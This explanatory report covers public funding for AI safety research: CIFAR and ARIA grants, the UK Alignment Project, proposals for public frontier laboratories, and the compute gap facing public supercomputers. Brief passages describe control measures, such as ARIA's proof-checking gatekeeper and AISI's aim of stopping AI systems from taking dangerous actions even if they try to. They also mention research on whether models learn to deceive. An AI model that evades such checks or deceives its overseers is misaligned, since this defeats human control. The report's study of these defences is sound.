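Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2024 and gave part of the research to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a nonprofit in Toronto. The federally funded programme has a budget of C$27 million, according to Lowey (2025) in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Lowey reported that it would start with known current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival.

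CIFAR chooses the theme of each call, and researchers propose projects within it. Its first ten "Catalyst" projects, reported in June 2025, each received C$100,000 for one year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). CIFAR then gave two larger teams C$700,000 each over two years. One is working on ways to protect courts from AI-generated evidence, and the other on AI systems' bias against dialects (Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*).

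CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call issued that October, allowed only researchers in the social sciences and humanities to lead applications. CIFAR announced eight awards on 28 March 2026. They totalled just over C$1 million, according to Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026).

The previous month CIFAR (2026) had announced four technical projects as part of the Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI. Each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second, plus computing resources and expert help. All these awards total a little over C$4 million for 24 projects, about 15 per cent of the programme's budget. The grants are large enough to bring a philosopher or a statistician into the field, but a Catalyst team that paid two postdoctoral researchers for a year would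 have almost nothing left for compute.

### ARIA's plan for mathematical guarantees

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds fewer and much larger programmes. Its programme directors choose a technical goal and then look for teams to pursue it. In early 2024, ARIA published the plan for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme intended to show that people could use powerful AI in critical systems with mathematical guarantees about its behaviour.

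To apply the method to a power grid, for example, researchers first write a world model, a mathematical description of the grid and how it responds to events such as a surge in demand. They then write a specification of acceptable behaviour, which might set an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid and supplies a proof that the proposal meets the specification in the world model. A separate and much simpler program, the "gatekeeper", checks the proof and blocks any proposal whose proof fails.

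One kind of proof uses a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state the system could be in. If the number is zero or less at the start, is above zero in every dangerous state, and never rises while the AI is in control, the system can never reach a dangerous state. Finding such a function may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

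The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the model leaves out one way a power line can fail, the AI's plan could pass the check and still cause a blackout. The method also suits a power grid much better than a general chatbot, because nobody knows how to write a complete world model of the people a chatbot talks to.

ARIA divided the work among several groups. One call offered £14.2 million to three to six teams for software and tools to help people review the proofs. These projects would last 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*). In April 2025 nine teams began work on applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers (University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million to one nonprofit, which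 would train AI systems to do the modelling and find the proofs.

### Why ARIA changed direction

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. A specialised team now seemed much less valuable, because companies' general models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they did not stop at once. The chief executive agreed to stop, and ARIA cancelled the competition just before applications closed.

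The £18 million went into the proof tools instead. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main application. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

The programme's purpose also changed. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a gatekeeper. By May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, considered timely international agreement on this less likely and had turned to making society more resilient. ARIA also acknowledged that events had disproved its assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Most of the new work therefore protects the software that an AI might attack, rather than constraining the AI itself as originally planned.

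Proving that software is secure used to take too much labour for most purposes. According to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), specialists needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system. AI models can now do some of this work. In a test with 12,504 specifications, they produced verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in one programming language but only 27 per cent in another.

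The winning teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, and then a separate team attacks it for a week. They use the last week to study the results and choose a harder target, which ARIA has to approve. ARIA is funding eight of these projects with £22 million (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). The projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

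ARIA was right to stop funding something that companies were about to supply anyway, and few public funders could have made that decision in one conversation. But the freedom to decide this way also makes ARIA a less predictable funder. It had offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million before it dropped the competition.

### The Alignment Project

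AISI runs the largest of the three grant programmes by number of projects. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and Microsoft was among the other new funders (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The British contribution is not purely arm's-length funding, because it comes through AISI's own department as well as ARIA and UK Research and Innovation.

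More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and AISI shortlisted 101, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Sixty won funding, or about one in 13 applications. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects.

AISI sets the fund's research priorities, which include how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Researchers can also propose work outside these priority areas. AISI staff review short initial applications, and a staff member then helps each shortlisted team improve its proposal over three or four weeks. A panel that excludes these staff members assesses the final proposals, and a selection board decides which to fund.

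Three of the projects show the range of subjects:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how rules and incentives affect AI systems. One question is whether making a system deliberately forget something could improve its behaviour.
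- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method borrowed from physics. Existing methods produce good models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions the training will settle on. The new method should reach different solutions with known probabilities, which might make it possible to steer training away from unsafe ones.

These plans have not yet produced results. Projects last one year by default, so most of the first group will not finish before 2027.

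The company money raises a question of independence, because AISI tests OpenAI's models and also runs a fund that OpenAI helps pay for. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection process and only allowed more of the already vetted projects to go ahead. That is credible, since OpenAI joined late in the first round. But the fund's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could have more say in a future round over which projects its money supports.

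The advisory board also has members with ties to the companies and to applicants. It includes a Google DeepMind researcher and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, as well as Bengio, whose nonprofit won a grant. AISI's rules require reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and advisers do not necessarily help choose the winners. Even so, AISI could reassure unsuccessful applicants by publishing who took part in each decision.

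### From the call to the first payment

AISI had run two smaller schemes before the Alignment Project. Its Systemic Safety grants, worth up to £200,000 each, went to 20 projects on the wider social effects of AI. The £5 million Challenge Fund offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on security and misuse (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*).

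| Scheme | Call opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Systemic Safety grants | 15 October 2024 | Announced 3 April 2025 | 5½ months |
| AISI Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | Decisions as applications arrived | 8 to 10 weeks (planned) |
| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | Announced 20 February 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| CIFAR's second Catalyst projects | October 2025 | Announced 28 March 2026 | About 5 months |
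| ARIA cybersecurity projects | 20 May 2026 | Due 31 July 2026 | 10 weeks (planned) |

The British government originally advertised the Systemic Safety awards as "fast grants" (UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*). The Alignment Project was also meant to be quicker than it was. Under the timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply*, applicants would hear by 19 November, but the government announced the awards three months after that date. AISI had allowed only a week to screen the first applications, and there were more than 800.

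The money takes even longer to arrive. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A team that started work when the government announced the awards would have received its first payment in late March 2026 at the earliest, almost eight months after the call. A large university can cover a few months of salaries, but a small nonprofit may struggle to. ARIA planned for its cybersecurity teams to start on 1 September, 15 weeks after the call.

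Hiring adds another delay. UK AISI wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement, and recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months. Applicants pointed out at an online briefing that this left no time to recruit anyone. AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that they could build recruitment into their timetable and ask for a later start.

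In explaining ARIA's change of direction, Dalrymple mentioned four or five frontier model releases in 12 months, or roughly one every two and a half to three months. At that pace, companies would release two or three models while AISI was choosing its Alignment Project grants, and six to eight between the call and the end of a one-year project.

This delay matters a great deal to someone who proposes to test a particular model's safeguards, because customers may have stopped using that model by the time the results appear. AISI's own staff published their tests of Mythos within a week of its announcement, and no grant programme could have responded so quickly. The delay matters little to an economist working on incentives, whose theorems remain valid after a company releases a new model.

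### When a project needs an unreleased model or thousands of chips

None of the three programmes includes access to unreleased models in its grants. The Alignment Project provides cloud computing and model credits, which give researchers free or discounted use of a company's AI models. These credits make experiments cheaper but do not let researchers examine the weights or see a model before customers do. ARIA advised its cybersecurity teams to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on" (ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*).

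A grant holder who needs to study a model's internal workings can use an open-weight model, though these trail the best closed ones by some months. They could also negotiate with a company directly, or give a promising method to AISI to try. AISI told applicants to the Challenge Fund that their research could be applied to "real world model testing". AISI's staff would probably have to run such a test, and its agreements with the company would limit what the grant holder could learn.

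There is more help with compute, but not on the scale of a frontier laboratory. Amazon Web Services offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud credits (UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Divided equally among the 60 projects, this would be about £83,000 each. If an advanced chip costs £2 an hour to rent, £83,000 would pay for 1,000 chips for less than two days. AISI can give more to the projects that need it, but a few large experiments would use up the whole amount. Its grants also cannot pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, so a team cannot use one to build its own computing cluster.

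ARIA is more generous, and expects each cybersecurity team to spend up to £200,000 on compute in an average eight-week cycle. At the same price, this would keep about 75 chips running continuously. Using 1,000 chips for one cycle would cost £2.7 million, almost all of an average grant. Academics can also apply for time on public supercomputers, but AISI has priority access to those machines. A project that needs thousands of chips for months does not fit any of these programmes.

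### What outside researchers add

OpenAI accepts that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute. But it argues that frontier laboratories have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research, including theory and ideas that do not fit a company's plans. OpenAI has some interest in this division of labour, which would leave the study of its most advanced models largely to its own staff. The argument is still a good one for the projects that AISI chose, which mostly need time and expertise in fields such as mathematics and economics.

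Grants reach people whom a government unit could not hire. Few professors at Yale or Stanford would give up their posts to become British civil servants, but they may spend part of a year on a problem that AISI has described well. Supporting many groups also protects against a shared mistake, to the extent that their projects differ. If 60 projects each had an independent 3 per cent chance of an important discovery, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent. The number of projects would not help if they all depended on the same wrong assumption, so a funder with a narrow list of priorities could lose much of the benefit.

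Supporters of grants also expect them to outlast political changes. Safeguarded AI has kept its £59 million budget under three British Prime Ministers, and Canada's programme made its first awards after a change of Prime Minister in March 2025. However, AISI's budget has survived the same changes in Britain, so the British record does not show that grants are safer than a unit inside a ministry. The American centre is a better argument for grants, because the White House could remove the centre's director and restrict its reports, but would have found it harder to do the same to dozens of universities in several countries.

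A signed grant secures money for one project but does not guarantee later funding rounds. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August AISI had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*). Researchers who had planned to apply, or to hire someone with the money, had to look elsewhere for funding.

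Secrecy is a harder problem than funding. AISI develops some of its tests with the security agencies, the police and the Home Office, and it does not publish all of its methods. The Alignment Project accepts researchers of any nationality in any country, subject to background checks on their organisations. This widens the pool of applicants, but AISI cannot assume they have the security clearance to see classified accounts of how an attacker might use a model. Without such information, an outside team can still design a better way to detect deception, but it would find it much harder to judge whether a model could help a hostile state attack a particular power network.

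## Proposals for a public laboratory on the scale of the companies

A large public laboratory could take on projects too big or too secret to fund through grants, because it would have its own computers, vet its staff and keep dangerous models on its premises. The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted "the same resources" as industry for the safety work of one small unit, whereas advocates of a public laboratory want an institution closer in size to the companies.

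### Sentinel

In the best-known British plan, Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, jointly proposed a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published their report on 12 June 2023, according to its *AI can shape the future of Britain* (2023). Rishi Sunak announced the same day that three frontier laboratories would share models with the government.

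Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, the text they wrote for the two politicians, gave Sentinel three jobs:

- Develop ways to examine, control and contain the most capable models, and work out how to regulate them at the same time.
- Keep Britain and its partners close to the frontier in their understanding of AI. Sentinel might, for example, judge whether superintelligent AI was likely within two years and help to coordinate a slowdown.
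- Support alternatives to large language models, especially algorithms that people can interpret and control. Companies might neglect these because they concentrate on what they can sell.

At first, companies would pledge to give Sentinel their code and other details of their models. If enough countries joined, the law could require it. Governments could also offer companies public data for training, or refuse to accept models above a certain level of ability until the developer had run Sentinel's evaluations.

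Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of a British regulator and, within five years, of an international one similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They reasoned that nobody yet understood AI models well enough to write lasting rules for them, so the people advising on rules also had to study the models. The plan hardly addresses a problem that the European AI Office has since faced: companies have less reason to volunteer weaknesses to a regulator's researchers.

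The plan also set four conditions, or "red lines", for Sentinel: enough money to work at the cutting edge, the same freedom from normal government procedures as ARIA, a technical expert in charge, and strong information security. Macon-Cooney and colleagues used Google DeepMind's budget before its 2023 merger as a guide to the money needed. That budget was about £1 billion a year, most of it probably for salaries and compute. They thought it better to fund nothing than a laboratory too small to matter globally.

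Their own examples weaken that claim. They praised Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, and EleutherAI, an open-source research group, for achieving a lot on relatively low budgets. Neither had to test and contain the most capable models, which is expensive, but the examples suggest that Sentinel could begin its third job, the search for alternative algorithms, with far less than £1 billion a year.

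Part of the money was to come from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". They wanted to wind down its AI work and have it concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of real objects or systems. Times Higher Education left out the word "AI" and reported a plan to wind down the institute's "functions", which made it sound as if the institute would close.

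The Turing's director, Sir Adrian Smith, called the comments about his institute "ill-informed" and said the think tank had not consulted widely. He pointed to the Turing's work with industry and public bodies, and argued that it was uniquely placed to give the government technical advice. He said the government should invest more in AI research to support that work. This was a fair defence of the Turing's applied research, but it did not address the plan's more specific criticism that the institute's latest AI strategy included little or nothing about large language models.

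### What the government took from the plan

Blair and Hague's influence on ministers, who had set up the Taskforce two months earlier, is hard to judge. Some of what they asked for happened. Ministers disbanded the AI Council, and the Taskforce's chair reported to the Prime Minister, although jointly with the Secretary of State. AISI has taken on much of Sentinel's first job and some of its second, including warning the Prime Minister about how fast AI is advancing. ARIA's original Safeguarded AI programme had similar aims to the third, but ARIA chose it independently.

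Ministers did not create the laboratory, so they moved no money to it from the Alan Turing Institute. They kept the Taskforce under normal Treasury controls, whereas Macon-Cooney and colleagues had wanted legislation to exempt it. AISI has no regulatory role and no legal right of access to companies' models. Its budget of £66 million a year is about a fifteenth of DeepMind's old budget. Britain also helped other countries set up institutes instead of inviting them into a shared one.

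AISI's record is evidence that a body of this size is worth funding, since companies fix faults that it finds. But Sentinel was also meant to study how models come to behave as they do, and AISI's researchers reportedly learn nothing about how the top models are trained.

### A CERN for AI

The international version of the idea is older. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist. Marcus wanted a collaboration as large as CERN, with scientists from many disciplines and results the whole world could use.

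People have since used the name for different kinds of institution. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes one that would only supply compute to large AI projects, another that would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and a third that would study how to understand and control AI systems.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes the safety version in more detail. Its "Safety Project" would use its compute, engineers and access to models to attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else. It would publish its safety findings. Member states could jointly own other inventions with commercial value, or license them cheaply, which would give more countries a reason to join.

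The most developed European plan aims instead to build models that can compete. The Belgian think tank Centre for Future Generations, then called the International Center for Future Generations, published it in 2024 as *CERN for AI*. The think tank judged the necessary investment too large for any single European government or company. Pataki and Reddel put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion. Pataki, Reddel and colleagues proposed one main site for researchers and one to five sites for computers, with private investors allowed in after screening.

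The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory that would stay under government control. The first members would be European countries and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a form of research partnership provided for in EU law.

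### The laboratory Europe is building

In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN, according to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024). Some researchers thought the Commission was borrowing CERN's name for something much weaker. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos called on a coalition of countries to build a real CERN for AI.

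France, Germany and the European Commission have started on a smaller project, a non-profit frontier laboratory they announced in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that by January it had the support of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March. But its funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February, according to Bertuzzi's (2026) *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*.

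The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) officially launched on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists seven founding countries: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. EFAI will start with more than €1 billion, of which private partners, including the chip maker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The countries plan to contribute 100 million chip-hours a year on public computers.

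That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. At a rental price of £2 an hour, the chip-hours would be worth £200 million a year, more than the €160 million from the private partners. The governments would therefore supply most of the compute and the companies most of the cash.

EFAI's budget is about 3 per cent of what Pataki and Reddel proposed, and safety is not its main purpose. The Élysée presents it as a way to keep talented researchers in Europe, make breakthroughs using open science and produce start-ups. The founders' earlier plans did call for models that were "more reliable" as well as more capable, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* urged the founders to make interpretability and human control central to the mission.

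The Commission is also funding a frontier model more directly, through a competition it opened in February 2026 to choose a single project to train one (European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026)). The winner, EUROPA, plans an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*.

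### Where the comparison with CERN fails

CERN's great advantage is stability. Its member states signed a treaty in 1953, and each pays a share of the budget based on its national income. No single government can close the laboratory or replace its head after an election. That protection would have helped the American centre in 2026. The budget also lets CERN plan decades ahead. It approved its largest collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008, and no other laboratory has built a more powerful one.

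AI hardware does not last like that. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a budget that covers one frontier model today would cover about a fortieth of the cost of one three years later. Even if costs only doubled each year, it would cover an eighth. A public laboratory at the frontier would need a growing budget, while treaties are better at guaranteeing a steady one.

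CERN also has no commercial rivals. A physicist who wants to use the world's most powerful collider has to go there, whereas an AI researcher can join a company that has more compute and pays better. CERN has little need for secrecy either, because its results are of little use to criminals or armies. An AI safety laboratory with tiers of membership would have to keep some of its work secret from some members.

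ITER, the international fusion project, shows that rival powers can share expensive research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that ITER's funders include the United States, China and Russia. But they agreed to build it when nobody was close to selling fusion power, whereas companies already earn billions from AI.

A shared laboratory could be spread across several sites. Kimmo Koski, the head of Finland's national computing centre, told Science|Business that expanding Europe's existing supercomputing partnerships would be cheaper and better than starting from scratch. Expanding them would also save time, but several sites would be harder to secure than one building if researchers had to handle dangerous models.

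### Public budgets and company spending

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $21 billion, or some $227 million a day. AISI's reported £360 million (about $480 million) would cover roughly two days of that spending.

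That comparison uses AISI's reported total rather than its budget for a single year, which OpenAI would spend in about nine hours. But much of OpenAI's money goes on serving customers, which no public laboratory would have to do, so the last column below assumes that half of its spending is on research. The true share may be higher or lower, but it would have to be tiny to close the gap.

| Public money | Approximate value in dollars | Days of OpenAI's total spending | Days if half is research |
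|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one year | $88 million | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| AISI, reported total | $480 million | 2 | 4 |
| EFAI, initial funding | $1.2 billion | 5 | 10 |
| CERN for AI, as Pataki and Reddel propose | $35 billion to $40 billion | 150 to 180 | 300 to 350 |

DeepMind's £1 billion a year is a more useful guide to the cost of a research laboratory, although it predates the recent growth in spending and paid for far more than safety. A public body that studied only safety could match the companies' safety teams for much less than a whole company costs. It would cost far more if it also had to train a frontier model.

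### Whether a public laboratory should train frontier models

The best scientific reason to build a public laboratory that trains its own model is that it would have the weights, the data and a record of every stage of training without asking a company. Its researchers could train two models that differed only in one part of their data and see whether both learned to deceive. AISI cannot run that experiment on a finished model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers can run it with small models, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable ones.

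Advocates also argue that a public laboratory would do research that companies avoid. The Centre for Future Generations expects a non-profit to be freer to try unfamiliar methods because it would not face the same pressure to "release or perish". The evidence so far is mixed. ARIA gave up its plan for a specialised research team because it expected companies to overtake the team. EFAI's early priorities include robotics, but also AI agents and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), which companies already work on intensively.

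Public money brings its own pressures, because governments that pay for a laboratory to make their industries more competitive will want models and start-ups. EFAI's founders intend to pass successful projects on once "private capital can take over", so creating new AI companies is part of the plan. EFAI's largest cash contributions also come from business, and AMD has an interest in which chips the laboratory's researchers learn to use.

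One worry is that a public laboratory would become another competitor in the race to build more capable AI. Macon-Cooney and colleagues recognised this risk and wanted Sentinel, their proposed laboratory, to study frontier AI and advance it only if safety improved too. That limit would be hard to keep, because they also hoped Sentinel would invent safer algorithms as powerful as existing ones, and a company could use such an algorithm to build a more powerful system.

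*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises two further risks that apply even to a project devoted to safety. The project could spread technology that has military or criminal uses, and leading companies might do less safety research if governments were paying for it. To reduce these risks, the paper suggests strict limits on membership, strong information security, and joint or advisory posts for the companies' own safety researchers. Joint posts would bring in expertise but make the project somewhat less independent.

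At its present size, EFAI is unlikely to make the leading companies speed up their work. Open publication is the more immediate concern, because anyone could use EFAI's results, including developers with weaker safeguards. A laboratory with €30 billion could do more valuable research, but it would also put more pressure on the companies to speed up.

The time needed to start work is a problem for any new institution. EFAI should start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is about a year and a half after its announcement. Britain's Taskforce, by contrast, had demonstrations ready within five months of hiring its chair.

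A public laboratory could avoid much of the cost, and most of the risk of joining the race, by studying the companies' most capable models and training only smaller ones itself. To study those models, it would need the companies' consent or a law requiring them to cooperate. The European AI Office has such a law for models on the market, but only about 40 safety specialists to use it.

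## Public supercomputers and the compute gap

Even a public laboratory that trained only small models would need a supercomputer, and few universities can afford one. Britain has built a large machine for its researchers to share. The United States has pooled time on existing government computers with donations from companies. Both provide far less computing power than a frontier laboratory has, and this difference is the compute gap. It rules out some kinds of safety research but barely affects others.

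### Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful supercomputer. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an H100 AI chip (University of Bristol, *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*). The government paid £225 million to build it and expected to spend another £75 million running it for five years (TechFinitive, *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*). If every chip were always busy, the total would come to about £1.26 per chip-hour, compared with perhaps £2 to rent a similar chip.

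Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer* reported that the first 168 chips went into service in 2024, with AISI among the planned users. The full machine opened on 17 July 2025. University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* says that computers of this size usually take three to five years from funding to use, but this one took less than two. The builders saved time by using prefabricated modules instead of a conventional building.

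Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme that gives researchers and small companies free computer time. The programme's other site is Cambridge, where a new machine, Zenith, replaced an older one in June 2026. The consultants who evaluated AIRR for the government judged its start a success, with 414 projects at 43 universities, but saw early signs that demand was reaching the limits of the machines (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*).

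Isambard-AI ranked eleventh in the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful computers in November 2025, and fifteenth a year later. Many companies do not enter their clusters, so its true position is probably lower.

### Who gets the time

Researchers and companies can get time on Isambard-AI in several ways.

| Route | Intended users | Chip-hours per project | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers, including first-time users | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
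| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects that fit national science priorities | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups in which the government invests | Up to 1 million | Not stated |

The first three routes come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and the last from the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A full Gateway award would run fewer than five chips continuously for three months, while the largest Open Access award would run 160 for a year. The 2026 Open Access call offered a total of about 8 million chip-hours, according to UKRI's *AI open access call*. That is about a sixth of the 48 million Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

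The Open Access priorities include nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies, but do not list AI safety by name. A safety researcher outside government might qualify under the broader heading of AI-driven research, or could start with a Gateway award.

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised AISI "priority access" to AIRR. In 2025 a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament promised "dedicated access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. Neither document specifies a share, and the industry body techUK said at the time that the new allocation model needed more detail. The university's share is about 5 per cent, according to TechInformed. Each 1 per cent of the machine is about 54 chips, worth nearly £1 million a year at £2 per chip-hour.

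A larger share of Isambard-AI would do little to help AISI test unreleased models, because AISI would need the weights to run them there, and companies generally keep those on their own servers. The machine is more useful for studying open-weight models and for experiments that involve training.

### The American resource

In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation opened a far smaller pilot with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners. Researchers and teachers apply for computing time, and the organisers match each project to a suitable computer or cloud service, as the pilot has no flagship machine. The first call asked for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which gave safety a clearer place than it had in AIRR's Open Access priorities. The first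 35 projects won time in May 2024.

One of the pilot's first machines was Summit, a 2018 Energy Department supercomputer with 27,648 chips. Each chip was about an eighth as fast at AI arithmetic as one of Isambard-AI's, so the British machine was faster overall with a fifth as many chips. The department retired Summit in November 2024. Borrowing computers made the pilot cheap to start, but its organisers could not control when the machines were replaced.

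Companies supplied much of the rest. Nvidia promised $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of model credits for research on safety and the social effects of AI. In 2025 the National Science Foundation invited bids to set up a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. That money was for managing the resource, so agencies and donors would still have to supply the chips.

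### How far ahead the companies are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies owned 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of all capacity, so the exact share is uncertain, but machines missing from the data can't alone explain such a large change.

The largest cluster in their data, Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, about 37 times as many as Isambard-AI. By November 2026 a newer site in the same state, SpaceX's Colossus 2, was the world's largest, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. One of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

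Researchers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. Each of Isambard-AI's chips can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers have commonly used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. The whole machine would then manage:

5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 530 days if nobody else used the machine. A cluster of 200,000 similar chips would finish it in about two weeks.

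The University of Bristol advertises a much higher speed, 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That figure is for less precise arithmetic, which is faster, and assumes the chips can skip many multiplications by zero. Training at lower precision could shorten the run, perhaps by half, but would not close the gap.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Isambard-AI could therefore, in principle, train a model of that size in under 18 months, provided its users knew Anthropic's methods and had its data. When Isambard-AI opened, its director told TechInformed that training a model of the latest generation would take a few weeks. In four weeks it could perform about 5 × 10²⁴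 operations, a twentieth of 10²⁶.

The final training run accounts for part of a company's spending on compute. Researchers first test data, model designs and training methods on smaller models, and some larger runs fail. Two hundred trials that each used 1 per cent of the final run's compute would together use twice as much as the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that most of it went on experiments rather than the final training of released models.

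Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need compute to run the experiments that lead to those algorithms. A government that could afford only one frontier training run could not also run the experiments needed to work out how best to do it.

### A twentyfold expansion

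Britain plans to spend more than £1 billion making AIRR at least 20 times as powerful by 2030. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the government would invest up to £2 billion in public compute by then, including a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June the government announced £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026). This may be the Edinburgh machine or an additional one.

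Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, a little over half as many as Colossus had in early 2025. Pilz and colleagues also found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months. If that continued for five years, the leading machines would become about 100 times as powerful while AIRR became 20 times as powerful, and the ratio between them would grow about fivefold.

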